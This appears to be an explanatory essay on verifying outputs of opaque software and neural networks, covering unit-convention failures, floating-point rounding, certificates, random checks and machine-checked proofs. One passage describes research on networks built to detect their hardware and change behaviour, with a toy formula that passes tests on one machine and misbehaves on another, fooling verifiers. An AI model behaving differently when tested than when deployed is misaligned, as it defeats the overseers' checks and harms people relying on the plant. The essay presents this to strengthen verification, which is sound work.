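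NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of an error by a factor of 4.45. The weather satellite cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. It used spinning flywheels to control its orientation. Sunlight pressed unevenly on its lopsided solar panel, which made the wheels build up momentum, and small thrusters fired from time to time to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so the navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) needed to know the impulse of every firing, which is the force multiplied by the time it acts.

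NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of the spacecraft to a program on the ground. The navigators took the size of each thruster push from a file this program produced. The project's interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. The pushes also came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because nobody had told them how the solar panel would affect the flywheels.

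The last planned course correction, on 15 September 1999, should have brought the orbiter to within 226 km of the surface of Mars. Over the following week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The spacecraft could survive a pass at 80 km, but when engineers later recalculated the path with the right units, they got 57 km.

The navigators could see in April, five months before the orbiter was lost and within a week of starting to use the file, that it understated the effect of the firings. But they could measure the spacecraft's speed only along the line of sight from Earth, and most of each push went sideways. They also raised the problem by email rather than through the project's formal system for reporting anomalies. Meanwhile the orbiter's own computer was calculating the same velocity changes in the correct units and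 sending them to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the error. Engineers found it on 29 September, six days after the orbiter disappeared. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, emphasised the failure to recognise and correct a simple mistake.

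In practice the navigators were relying on an opaque system. They received numbers from software they had not helped test, and their only evidence of an error was that the numbers fit poorly with other measurements. Anyone who had compared the code with the specification could have found the missing conversion. Tracing a single firing of known strength through to the file would also have revealed it, without anyone reading the code.

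### Reference points

Two systems can both use metres but measure from different starting points. The Zugspitze, a mountain on the border between Germany and Austria, is 2,962.08 m high in German records and 2,962.33 m in Austrian ones. Germany measures heights from the sea level at Amsterdam, Austria from Trieste and Switzerland from Marseille. *D-A-CH-Geoid and European Alps Geoid*, a guide from Germany's federal mapping agency (BKG), explains that average sea level differs from coast to coast, so every height depends on a convention about where zero is.

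In 2003, builders were constructing a bridge across the Rhine between the German and Swiss towns of Laufenburg. As the two halves approached each other, one was 54 cm higher than the other, and the builders had to lower the German side. The Local's *The bridges of a meddlesome canton* (2010) says the Germans did not know that the Swiss measured heights from the level of the Mediterranean. *Measure twice and cut once*, an article by the shipping-software company Marine Digital that repeats a Swiss newspaper's quotes from the site manager, says the engineers knew about a 27 cm difference from the start but somehow doubled it.

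Neither account is an official investigation, but the arithmetic fits the second better. Swiss height figures near the border are larger than German ones for the same point. With a difference of 27 cm, a road surface at 300.27 m in Swiss figures is at 300.00 m in German figures. If the Germans had not known about the difference, they would have built to 300.27 m on their own scale and ended up 27 cm too high. If somebody knew about it but added 27 cm instead of subtracting it, they would have built to 300.54 m and ended up 54 cm too high, which is the gap both accounts report.

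BKG guards against this on its map of height differences by telling users to add the printed value to heights in the first country to get heights in the second. Even with the right sign, no single value works for the whole border. BKG's *Online height transformation in the border areas of Germany, Austria and Switzerland* gives a difference of about 32 cm near Basel and 36 cm near Schaffhausen, mainly because the two countries correct their measurements for gravity in different ways.

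Pressure readings in the cooling loop have the same problem. Some sensors measure from a vacuum (absolute pressure) and others from the surrounding air (gauge pressure), and the two scales are about 1 bar apart. Suppose the controller keeps the pump running as long as the inlet pressure is above zero on the gauge scale. A reading of 0.8 bar from an absolute sensor satisfies this rule, although the inlet is about 0.2 bar below the surrounding air and the pump may be drawing in air through a leaking seal.

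### One word for two operations

A difference in definition is harder to spot because no unit is missing. Programming languages disagree, for example, about the remainder when −7 is divided by 3. C and Java give −1, and Python gives 2. Both answers satisfy the rule that the quotient times 3 plus the remainder must equal −7:

−7 = 3 × (−2) + (−1)

−7 = 3 × (−3) + 2

The languages differ only in which way they round the quotient, and for positive numbers they always agree.

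Suppose the cooling program stores a flow setting for each hour of the day, numbered 0 to 23, and looks up the setting from five hours ago. At 3 a.m. it calculates the remainder when 3 − 5 = −2 is divided by 24. Python gives 22, which correctly means 10 p.m., but C gives −2, which is not an entry in the table. The C program may then send the pump whatever number is stored next to the table in memory. An engineer who translates the program from Python to C and tests it during office hours won't see the fault, because it appears only between midnight and 5 a.m.

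Angles cause similar trouble. Navigators measure clockwise from north, while mathematicians measure anticlockwise from east, so a compass bearing of 30° is a mathematical angle of 60°. The two conventions agree at 45°, so a test at that angle cannot reveal that they have been confused.

Aerospace software often describes a vehicle's orientation with a quaternion, a set of four numbers. For a turn through an angle θ about an axis, one of the four is cos(θ/2), and the other three are the direction of the axis multiplied by sin(θ/2). Some programs put the cosine first and others put it last. A quarter-turn about the vertical z axis is (0.707, 0, 0, 0.707) with the cosine first, but a program that puts it last will read the same numbers as a quarter-turn about the horizontal x axis.

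There are also two rules for multiplying quaternions, which is how software combines one turn with another. William Rowan Hamilton's original rule gives i × j = k, while a rule common in spacecraft work gives i × j = −k. Switching rules has the same effect as reversing the order of the two turns. A box given a quarter-turn about x and then a quarter-turn about z ends up facing a different way than it would if the order were reversed. Two turns about the same axis give the same result under both rules, so a test has to use two different axes. In a related mistake on a real mission, incorrect quaternion specifications and file-format errors kept the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators from using the thruster file for the first four months of the flight.

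### Arithmetic with a limited number of digits

Computers usually store measurements as floating-point numbers, which hold a fixed number of significant digits and a scale, much like scientific notation. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53. The number 2²⁴ is 16,777,216. Single precision can hold it exactly, but the next number it can hold is 16,777,218, so a computer that adds 1 to 2²⁴ has to round the result, and under the usual rule it rounds back down to 2²⁴. Therefore

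2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in single precision

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 1 in double precision

The order of operations also matters. If a single-precision computer works out 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Floating-point addition, unlike addition on paper, can give different totals in different orders because the computer rounds after each step, and changing the order changes the intermediate results it rounds.

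A meter on the cooling loop could run into this limit. Suppose it adds 1 to a single-precision total for every litre that passes. At 47.8 litres a second, the total reaches 16,777,216 after about 97 hours and stays there, because rounding removes each further litre. If the plant uses this total to schedule a filter change every 20 million litres, the total will never reach the point where a change is due.

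#### The Patriot at Dhahran

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, kept time by counting tenths of a second from the moment its operators switched it on. To predict where an incoming missile would appear next, its computer had to multiply this count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends (0.000110011001100…), just as 1/3 never does in decimal. The computer's registers had only 24 bits, so it cut the number short. *R-17 VS Patriot*, an article by PVS-Studio, a company that sells bug-finding software, puts the loss at 0.000000095 s per tick. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, this adds up to 0.34 s.

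GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, gives matching figures and shows how the error grew. The system searched for its target only inside a small predicted region called the range gate, and as the clock fell behind, the gate moved away from the target.

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
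| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

(The distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 m/s. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 mph, or 1,676 m/s, which would make the last shift 575 m.) After about 20 hours, the target lay outside the range gate. Rounding 0.1 to the nearest available number instead of cutting it off would have reduced the error to a quarter, but the system would still have lost its target after about 80 hours.

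On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when an Iraqi Scud arrived. The battery did not engage it, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Two weeks earlier, the Army had received Israeli data showing a 20% shift of the range gate after eight hours of operation. Officials changed the software but assumed that nobody else ran the system for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February. Until then, restarting the system every few hours would have reset the clock to zero, and each restart took 60 to 90 seconds.

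A clock that is wrong by one part in a million should be accurate enough to track a missile, because the prediction depends on the short time between two radar readings, and an error common to both cancels out. PVS-Studio mentions that programmers had corrected the time calculation in some parts of the software but not in others. If so, the computer may have compared an accurate time with an inaccurate one, making the partial correction worse than none. The designers also intended the Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours. An operating domain that covers heat loads or target speeds but not running time would omit the condition that mattered here.

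#### The Pentium

The Patriot's computer worked as designed, but Intel's early Pentium processors divided certain numbers incorrectly. For 4195835 / 3145727, the faulty chips gave 1.33373907 instead of 1.33382045. Multiplying the faulty answer by 3145727 gives 4195579, which is 256 too small.

The chip calculated each quotient using a lookup table with five wrong entries. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, found the fault in 1994 while adding up reciprocals of prime numbers. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would trigger it. In the cooling loop, an error of the same relative size would change the flow by 0.003 kg/s, far less than the pump could respond to. But a calculation that subtracts two nearly equal quotients could lose every meaningful digit.

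### Why none of this is a rival mathematics

A machine would have a mathematics of its own only if it gave a different answer from everyone else to a fully stated question and was still right. None of the cases above meets that standard. The figures 757 and 2,867 describe the same flow, the first in gallons a minute and the second in litres a minute. The remainders −1 and 2 are answers to two different questions. The result 0 is correct for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision, taken from left to right with the usual rounding, and every machine that follows those rules will get it. The Pentium was given a fully stated question and got the answer wrong.

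Mathematicians work with systems that seem to contradict each other. The angles of a triangle add up to 180° on a flat surface and to more than 180° on a sphere. Each statement is true of its own surface, but a surveyor has to decide which surface is closer to the ground. Over 10 km, the Earth curves almost 8 m away from a flat plane, so two teams working toward each other will not meet if they choose different surfaces, and the choice belongs on the list of conventions. Likewise, a neural network might add numbers by a method no one has seen before, but if its sums are correct, they match those from any other correct method. A program that appears to add but actually computes quus, a rule that matches addition only for small numbers, is computing the wrong function.

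This is partly reassuring about opaque systems, because all four incidents involved ordinary software, hardware or surveying that people could in principle have inspected. An engineer can also test a system's conventions through its inputs and outputs, without seeing inside it. If a program works in gallons throughout, one comparison with a flow meter that reads in litres reveals the factor of 3.785.

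It is hard to confirm that a trained network uses the same units throughout. In a readable program, an engineer can search for the unit conversion and see when it applies, but a trained network may have no identifiable conversion step. Suppose its developers trained it on records from two plants without noticing that the small plant logged flows in litres and the large one in gallons. The network could learn to output litres for small loads and gallons for large ones. No single unit label would then be correct, and an engineer who tested only small loads would wrongly approve litres for all loads. So with a learned system, someone has to check the units in the training data as well, and the test cases have to cover the whole operating domain.

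### The same network on other hardware

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products, of which there may be thousands. To save time, graphics processors split this sum into parts and combine the partial results in an order that can change between machines or even between runs. Changing the order changes the rounding, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

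Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, treat the network on paper and the network in use as two different mathematical objects. The network on paper uses exact numbers, while the output of the network in use depends on its environment, which includes the hardware, the number format, the software's shortcuts and the order of operations. Where the order varies at random, they describe the output for a given input as a set of possible values. They cite Schlögl and colleagues (2023), who found that the choice of platform significantly affects a network's output, and Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025), who produced adversarial inputs, which make a network go wrong, just by changing the order of operations.

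When a network sets a flow, such rounding differences are normally far too small for a pump to respond to. They matter more when a network has to select one of several options. If a network that monitors the sound of pumps scores "replace the bearing" at 0.5000001 and "keep it" at 0.4999999, a change in the last digit can reverse the advice. Language models make such selections constantly because they produce text in small pieces, each of which influences those that follow. When two candidates are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change one word and then the rest of the text. An engineer who repeats a language model's calculation on another computer may therefore get different stated reasoning, and sometimes a different answer, even with all deliberate randomness switched off.

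A mismatch between two runs is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Two copies of a network also share the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the answer is right.

The difference between environments can also be arbitrarily large if someone wants it to be. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of the computer they are running on and change their behaviour accordingly. A toy version for the cooling loop takes one line:

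flow = 47.8 − 40 × (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴)

In single precision the bracket is 0 and the flow is 47.8 kg/s. In double precision the bracket is 1, the flow drops to 7.8 kg/s and the water warms by 61 K. If the supplier demonstrates the program on a single-precision machine, it passes every test. With more elaborate networks, the researchers got false results from every verifier (software meant to prove things about a network) they tried. An honest developer would be very unlikely to produce such a switch by accident. It is much more likely that a supplier will move a network to a cheaper chip or a shorter number format after the plant has accepted it.

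One remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of some small unit, such as a thousandth of a kilogram per second. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the register. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because it keeps the rounding error within known limits. It covers a narrower range of values than floating-point arithmetic.

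Engineers could also require the system to reproduce its outputs bit for bit. Investigators could then replay an accident, and any unexplained difference would be a sign that something had changed. But exact repetition usually makes a network slower, and many suppliers of online models do not offer it. It seems unnecessary for a pump setting, where a stated tolerance is enough. For text, or for a choice between options, it is safer to store the output when it first appears, because it may be impossible to reproduce. This is another reason to follow the North Carolina board's advice to keep records of inputs and outputs.

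### Agreeing conventions before the equipment runs

The engineer begins by writing an interface document, which lists every quantity that passes between two systems and defines each one exactly. A short document would do for the cooling loop.

| | Heat load, sent to the program | Flow, sent to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Heat passing into the water | Mass of water through the machine, not volume |
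| Unit | kW | kg/s |
| Sign | Positive when the water gains heat | Positive from inlet to outlet |
| Range | 0 to 2,400 | 0 to 65 |
| Number format | Double precision | Double precision |
| If the value is missing or out of range | The program reports a fault | The controller runs the pump at full flow |

The document reveals disagreements that neither side knew about. If the two Laufenburg teams really had not known each other's sea levels, a line headed "reference point" would have been enough to reveal the difference. But the document doesn't help if people fail to follow it. The Mars Climate Orbiter project had an interface specification with the correct unit, but according to NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers used it properly.

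Software can enforce part of the document. With unit-carrying data types, a program stores "757 US gallons per minute" instead of just "757". If another part of the program needs kilograms per second, the program either converts the value or won't run. Programmers can also define types for reference points, so that nobody can subtract a Marseille height from an Amsterdam height by mistake. These types would catch a missing conversion inside a single program, but not after a program writes its numbers to a file without units, as the thruster software did. They also cannot detect a wrong label. A neural network outputs a plain number and a person decides which unit to attach to it, so if that person is misinformed, the type will be wrong too. Unit types would not have helped the Patriot either, because its time was correctly in seconds.

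The engineer also needs reference cases, which are inputs with answers she already knows. She should run them through the whole chain, from the program's input to the water in the pipe. For example, she enters 2,000 kW and reads the flow on a separate meter that shares no software with the controller. A reading of 12.6 kg/s shows her that a figure in gallons was used, even if the labels give a different unit. The Mars Climate Orbiter board found no sign that anyone had tested the thruster software from end to end in this way.

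Reference cases have to give different results under the rival conventions. A compass angle of 45° is therefore unsuitable, as is a temperature of −40°, which is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Zero is a poor choice for almost any unit. Even well-chosen cases will miss an error that depends on rare inputs or long running times. A tester would have been unlikely to find the Pentium's bad divisions by chance, and an hour's trial of the Patriot would have shown a shift of only 7 m. At least one test should therefore run for as long as the equipment will ever run without a restart. The Army ran an endurance test of this kind on the Patriot after the war.

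A round-trip test converts a value and then converts it back. If the program turns 47.8 kg/s into 757 gallons a minute and the controller's own routine turns 757 into 12.6 kg/s, the two conversions do not match. Round trips also reveal lost digits and, for certain pairs of numbers, faulty division. Multiplying the Pentium's quotient by the divisor, for example, gives a result 256 below the original number. Unlike a reference case, a round trip needs no known answer, so a computer can run millions of them overnight.

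Converting a result back to the starting system will miss any error that cancels on the way back. At Laufenburg, somebody who wrongly added 27 cm to a Swiss height and then subtracted 27 cm would have returned to the starting figure and felt reassured. Where it can, BKG's conversion service uses a better check, which recalculates the result by a different route, for example through satellite-based heights, and shows the user the difference. A sign error on one route would appear as a large difference. The check would still miss an error in data that both routes use.

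All these comparisons need a stated tolerance, because two correct systems will rarely agree to the last digit. For the cooling loop, the exact minimum is 757.3 US gallons a minute. Rounding it to 757 lets the water warm by 10.004 K, which is slightly over the limit. Water at 40 °C also weighs nearly 1% less per litre than the figure used in the conversion. The engineer can allow for both by asking for 5% more than the minimum, or 50.2 kg/s, and accepting any measured flow within 1.5 kg/s of that. At the lowest acceptable flow, 48.7 kg/s, the water warms by 9.8 K.

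A good tolerance is wider than the harmless differences and narrower than the error from the smallest fault worth catching. Setting one is easy here, since even confusing British and US gallons changes the flow by about a sixth. It is harder when small errors accumulate. The Patriot missile system's clock lost 0.000000095 s per tick, which almost any tolerance for a single tick would have allowed, so the limit has to apply to the total error after the longest permitted run.

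The engineer has to repeat the checks whenever either side changes, even if nobody at the plant made the change. German surveyors adopted a new height reference in the early 1990s. According to BKG, the familiar 27 cm difference at Laufenburg applies to the old reference, and the difference near the town is now 31 cm. A builder who uses 27 cm with current German heights will be 4 cm out, even if he applies the correction in the right direction.

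## Checking each answer without seeing how it was reached

Once the cooling program and the controller interpret 47.8 the same way, the engineer still has to find out whether 47.8 is right. She may not need to know how the program reached that number, because many answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, someone looking by hand for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could try dividing by each prime in turn, and would succeed only at the 23rd, 83. But anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them and be sure within a minute, whether the pair came from a careful search, a neural network or a lucky guess.

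The case for relying on an opaque system is strongest when engineers can check each answer without knowing how the system reached it. Test records and development methods are evidence about the system in general, so engineers have to infer from them whether the next answer is right. Checking the answer tests this directly. Even a program that computes quus instead of addition does no harm if a checker catches every wrong sum before anyone uses it.

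### Certificates

The factors of 8,051 can be checked by multiplying them, but other answers need to come with a proof. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that take an input x and return both an answer y and a certificate w, which is extra output that proves y correct for x. A separate and much simpler program, the checker, reads x, y and w and accepts only if w proves y correct. If it rejects, either the answer or the certificate is wrong, and the user discards both. The user doesn't have to understand how the program found w, but she does have to understand why a valid w proves y correct. Otherwise she would be trusting the certificate without understanding it, just as she would have trusted the answer.

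Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who wrote the paper with two others, came to this idea through a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. From 1991 the library included a test of whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on a flat sheet without any lines crossing. Designers of circuit boards with a single layer of copper face the same question. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a network that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The published method was correct, but the code contained a mistake. Neumann, Rizkallah and Schmidt note in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* that the mistake had gone unnoticed through years of intensive use.

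A drawing is a good certificate for "planar". For "non-planar", the corrected program identifies one of two forbidden patterns inside the network. One pattern is five points with a separate line joining each pair, ten lines in all. In any connected flat drawing, the number of points plus the number of regions equals the number of lines plus 2, counting the outside as a region. A flat drawing of this pattern would therefore need 10 + 2 − 5 = 7 regions. But each region has at least three lines on its border, and each line borders at most two regions, so ten lines allow at most 20/3 regions, which rounds down to six. The pattern therefore has no flat drawing, and a user can follow this argument without knowing how the program found the five points.

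Certificates also work for arithmetic. Suppose a program has to find the greatest common divisor of 391 and 299, the largest whole number that divides both, and returns 23. The engineer can confirm that 391 = 17 × 23 and 299 = 13 × 23, so 23 is a common divisor. But an answer of 1 would pass that test too. To show that 23 is the greatest, the program supplies the numbers −3 and 4 as a certificate:

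−3 × 391 + 4 × 299 = −1173 + 1196 = 23

Any number that divides both 391 and 299 must also divide 4 × 299 − 3 × 391, which equals 23, so no common divisor can be larger than 23. A program that wrongly returned 1 as the greatest common divisor could not produce a valid certificate, because adding multiples of 391 and 299 always gives a multiple of 23. A small extension of Euclid's ancient method for finding the divisor also produces the two multipliers, 4 and −3.

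### Proving that nothing better exists

Engineers often want the lowest-cost answer within certain limits. When the cost and the limited quantities are all sums of fixed multiples of the unknowns, the problem is a linear program. The certificate for its answer comes from a companion problem called the dual.

Suppose two chillers remove the 2,000 kW of heat that the cooling loop picks up. Chiller A uses 0.2 kW of electricity for each kilowatt of heat and can remove up to 1,200 kW. Chiller B uses 0.3 kW and can remove up to 1,500 kW. If A removes p and B removes q, the task is to make 0.2p + 0.3q as small as possible while p + q is at least 2,000. An opaque program returns p = 1,200 and q = 800, which costs 480 kW of electricity. It also returns 0.3 and 0.1 as a certificate, and the engineer uses these numbers to rewrite the cost:

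0.2p + 0.3q = 0.3(p + q) − 0.1p ≥ 0.3 × 2000 − 0.1 × 1200 = 480

The inequality holds because p + q is at least 2,000 and p is at most 1,200. So every permitted split requires at least 480 kW, and the program has found one that requires exactly 480 kW.

The same argument works with thousands of unknowns. The problem is to minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0, where x lists the unknowns, c lists their costs, and each row of A with its entry in b states one limit. A dual solution y assigns a price to each limit, with y ≥ 0 and Aᵀy ≤ c. Then

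b·y ≤ (Ax)·y = x·(Aᵀy) ≤ c·x

and b·y is a floor under the cost of every permitted answer. If the program's answer costs exactly b·y, nothing cheaper exists.

This check is useful in practice because commercial solvers use floating-point arithmetic, and McConnell and colleagues report that well-known ones fail on some problems. A checker can redo the final comparison in exact fractions. Version 4.2 of Mathematica, a general mathematics program, failed on a much simpler problem. It returned 2 as the smallest x that satisfied both x = 1 and x = 2, although no such x exists. Substituting 2 into x = 1 would have exposed the error.

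Checking that an answer is safe usually takes less work than checking that it is best. If the program had split the heat into 900 and 1,100 kW, the chillers would still have removed all of it without overloading. The engineer could confirm this with one addition and two comparisons, without a certificate. The chillers would use 510 kW of electricity, wasting 30 kW, but nobody would be in danger. She can therefore let an opaque program search for savings by any method and check only that its answer stays within the limits.

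She can't check an answer this way when it is itself a worst case. If a program reports that the hottest point in a machine reaches 80 °C, she can measure that point, but another point may be hotter. To rule that out, she needs a bound that holds for every point, as the 480 kW floor does for every split.

### Checks that use random numbers

Most opaque systems don't supply certificates. In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan began to study how to check a program by running it again on other inputs. Their checkers use random numbers and must, with high probability, accept if the program is right on every input and reject if the answer being tested is wrong. If that answer is right but the program is wrong on other inputs, the checker may either accept or reject.

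Suppose the cooling program has a bad entry at 2.05 MW. The correct flow is proportional to the load, so the flow for 2.05 MW should equal the sum of the flows for any two loads that add up to 2.05 MW. A checker picks 0.80 MW at random, runs the program on 0.80 and 1.25 MW, and gets 19.1 and 29.9 kg/s. If the program's direct answer for 2.05 MW is far from their sum, 49.0 kg/s, the checker rejects it. McConnell and colleagues describe a similar trick that can repair errors in an unreliable adding program:

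add(x, y) = add(add(x, r), add(y, −r))

Here r is a random number. If the program adds most pairs correctly, this will often give the right total even for a pair that it adds incorrectly when given that pair directly.

The comparison of flows doesn't meet Blum and Kannan's full standard, because it misses any error proportional to the load. A program that works in gallons or uses the wrong specific heat passes every time. The engineer still needs a reference case to catch such errors. McConnell and colleagues object more generally that Blum and Kannan's approach allows a checker to be very complex and still assumes that the checker is correct.

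In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple random check for matrix multiplication. (A matrix is a table of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices.) Suppose a program multiplies two n × n matrices A and B and returns C. Recalculating the product in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' checker instead fills a column r with random zeros and ones and tests whether

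A(Br) = Cr

This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a column, or 3n² multiplications of numbers in all. For n = 1,000, that is three million instead of a billion.

If C is correct, A(Br) and Cr always agree. If C is wrong, the check misses the error at most half the time. In that case D = AB − C has a non-zero entry in some column j, and the check misses the error only if Dr = 0. If every entry of r except the jth stays fixed, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes one of the totals in Dr by a non-zero amount, so that total cannot be zero both times. At least one of the two equally likely values therefore reveals the error. After 20 independent repetitions, the chance of missing a wrong product is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 30, it is less than one in 900 million.

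An engineer can rely on this figure in a safety case more than on a test record, because the checker supplies the randomness. The figure holds however the error arose and however often the plant runs at the load that triggers it, as long as nobody can predict r. But the check only confirms that the computer multiplied a network's matrices correctly, and the weights in those matrices may still give the wrong flow. Floating-point rounding also makes the two sides differ slightly even when the multiplication is correct, so the checker needs a tolerance and will miss errors smaller than that.

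### Substituting the answer into the plant's equations

Engineers commonly check a calculated answer by putting it back into the equations it should satisfy. The difference between the two sides is the residual. For the cooling loop, one multiplication is enough:

47.8 × 4.186 × 10 = 2,001 kW

The heat load is 2,000 kW, so the residual is 1 kW, which comes from rounding the flow to one decimal place.

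The engineer could have found this flow with one division, so checking it saves no work. In a network of several hundred pipes, every flow depends on the others, and a program has to find them by repeatedly correcting its estimates. Checking the result is much less work, because the checker only has to confirm that as much water leaves each junction as enters it, and that any two routes between the same junctions have the same pressure drop.

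Suppose the cooling water splits into two branches, one for each half of the machine. The pressure drop in pascals is 100q² in branch A and 400q² in the narrower branch B, where q is the flow in kg/s. A program calculates 31.9 kg/s for A and 15.9 kg/s for B. The flows add up to 47.8 kg/s, and the pressure drops, 101.8 and 101.1 kPa, agree to within 1%, so the program has solved the equations correctly.

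But if each half of the machine gives off 1.0 MW, the water warms by 7.5 K in branch A and by 15.0 K in branch B. The mixed streams are 10 K warmer at the outlet, so the overall heat balance holds exactly even though half the machine exceeds its limit. The heat balance also contains no pressures, so it cannot reveal cavitation, in which the pressure at the pump's inlet falls so low (about 0.04 bar at 30 °C) that the water boils there. The bubbles then collapse inside the pump and wear away the metal. To catch both problems, the engineer has to add a temperature limit for each branch and a minimum inlet pressure to the specification.

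An answer with a small residual can also have a large error. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1. The wrong answer x = 2, y = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.001. The two equations are nearly identical, so many wrong answers almost satisfy both. The error in each unknown is 1,000 times the residual, so the engineer has to set a tolerance that allows for this. The cooling loop is easier to check, because a 1% error in the flow gives a 1% residual in the heat.

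### The loss of Sleipner A

In 1991, a simple calculation of this kind could have exposed an error that contributed to the loss of Sleipner A, a North Sea gas platform. The platform was to stand on a hollow concrete base 110 m high, made of 24 cells. The small triangular spaces where the cells met, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with water once the base was deep enough, so their walls had to withstand high pressure.

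On 23 August 1991, engineers were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord to prepare for fitting the deck. When it was about 5 m short of the planned depth, a tricell wall broke and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank and was destroyed. Nobody was hurt, but the loss totalled about $700 million.

The designers had used finite element analysis, in which a program divides a structure into small blocks and calculates the forces in them. According to SINTEF, the research institute that advised the owner's investigation, this analysis underestimated the shear stresses by 47%. Shear tends to slide one part of the wall past the next. The steel reinforcement in the wall was also poorly anchored. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that full-scale tests commissioned by the builder confirmed the cause.

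*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reports that a later analysis with better models of reinforced concrete predicted the wall would fail under 62 m of water, close to the 65 m or so at which it failed. The wall should have carried 70 m safely, and with a safety factor of 1.5 it would have held up to 105 m.

NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise for engineers who use simulation software, works out the shear by hand. A horizontal strip of the wall acts like a beam of length L under a uniform water pressure p. For each metre of height, the water pushes with a total force pL, and by symmetry each end of the beam carries half:

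V = pL / 2

The exercise's figures imply a length of 5 m. Under 65 m of seawater, the pressure is about 650 kPa, so each end carries about 1,625 kN per metre of height. An analysis that underestimated this force by 47% would have given about 860 kN. Anyone comparing the two numbers would have seen that something was badly wrong, even without knowing how the software worked.

The designers could have used the software to check their answer. A finite element program calculates stresses inside the blocks and forces at the points where blocks meet. When NAFEMS used distorted blocks similar to the designers', the shear calculated from the stresses was wrong by as much as 62%. The forces at the meeting points gave the exact shear however coarse the blocks were, because these forces must balance the water pressure.

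The designers checked some results by hand, but they relied on the software to select the locations. It examined several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads and picked out the critical ones. Because it underestimated the shear at the ends of the tricell walls, it omitted them. The designers could confirm the results at every selected location without learning that the most dangerous one was missing. The project's formal quality checks missed the error too.

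NAFEMS concludes that hand calculation would have been enough for the design. This may be too confident, because the designers also overestimated the wall's strength. Their method, based on the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, predicted failure at 120 m of water, almost twice the real figure. If that prediction already used the correct shear, the wall would have appeared to have a safety factor of about 1.7. An engineer who corrected the load but took the strength from the code might still have approved the wall. But a twofold difference between the load estimates would have given her a strong reason to examine it more closely.

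The engineers designed the replacement using the hand calculations they had relied on for the first platforms of this type 20 years earlier, because they expected the software to take a long time to fix and the delay was costing perhaps $1 million a day in lost gas production. They had designed the whole structure and built most of it before new computer results were available, and they fitted the deck successfully in April 1993. Collins and colleagues recommend that engineers always do hand calculations, however sophisticated their software is.

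### Machine-checked proofs

A certificate can also be a complete mathematical proof that a computer checks step by step. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal* (2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model drafts a proof, Lean checks it, and the model uses any error messages to revise it. Failed drafts do no harm, because the system outputs only a proof that Lean has accepted.

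On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, produced by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

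OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Lean would have rejected a proof step with the wrong sign, unless the theorem contained the same mistake.

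In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. He could accept the result without following the paper if it had a Lean proof, which a computer can check, but otherwise he would have no good reason to believe it. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. An engineer has even more reason to separate results with formal proofs from those without, and to treat the latter as unchecked.

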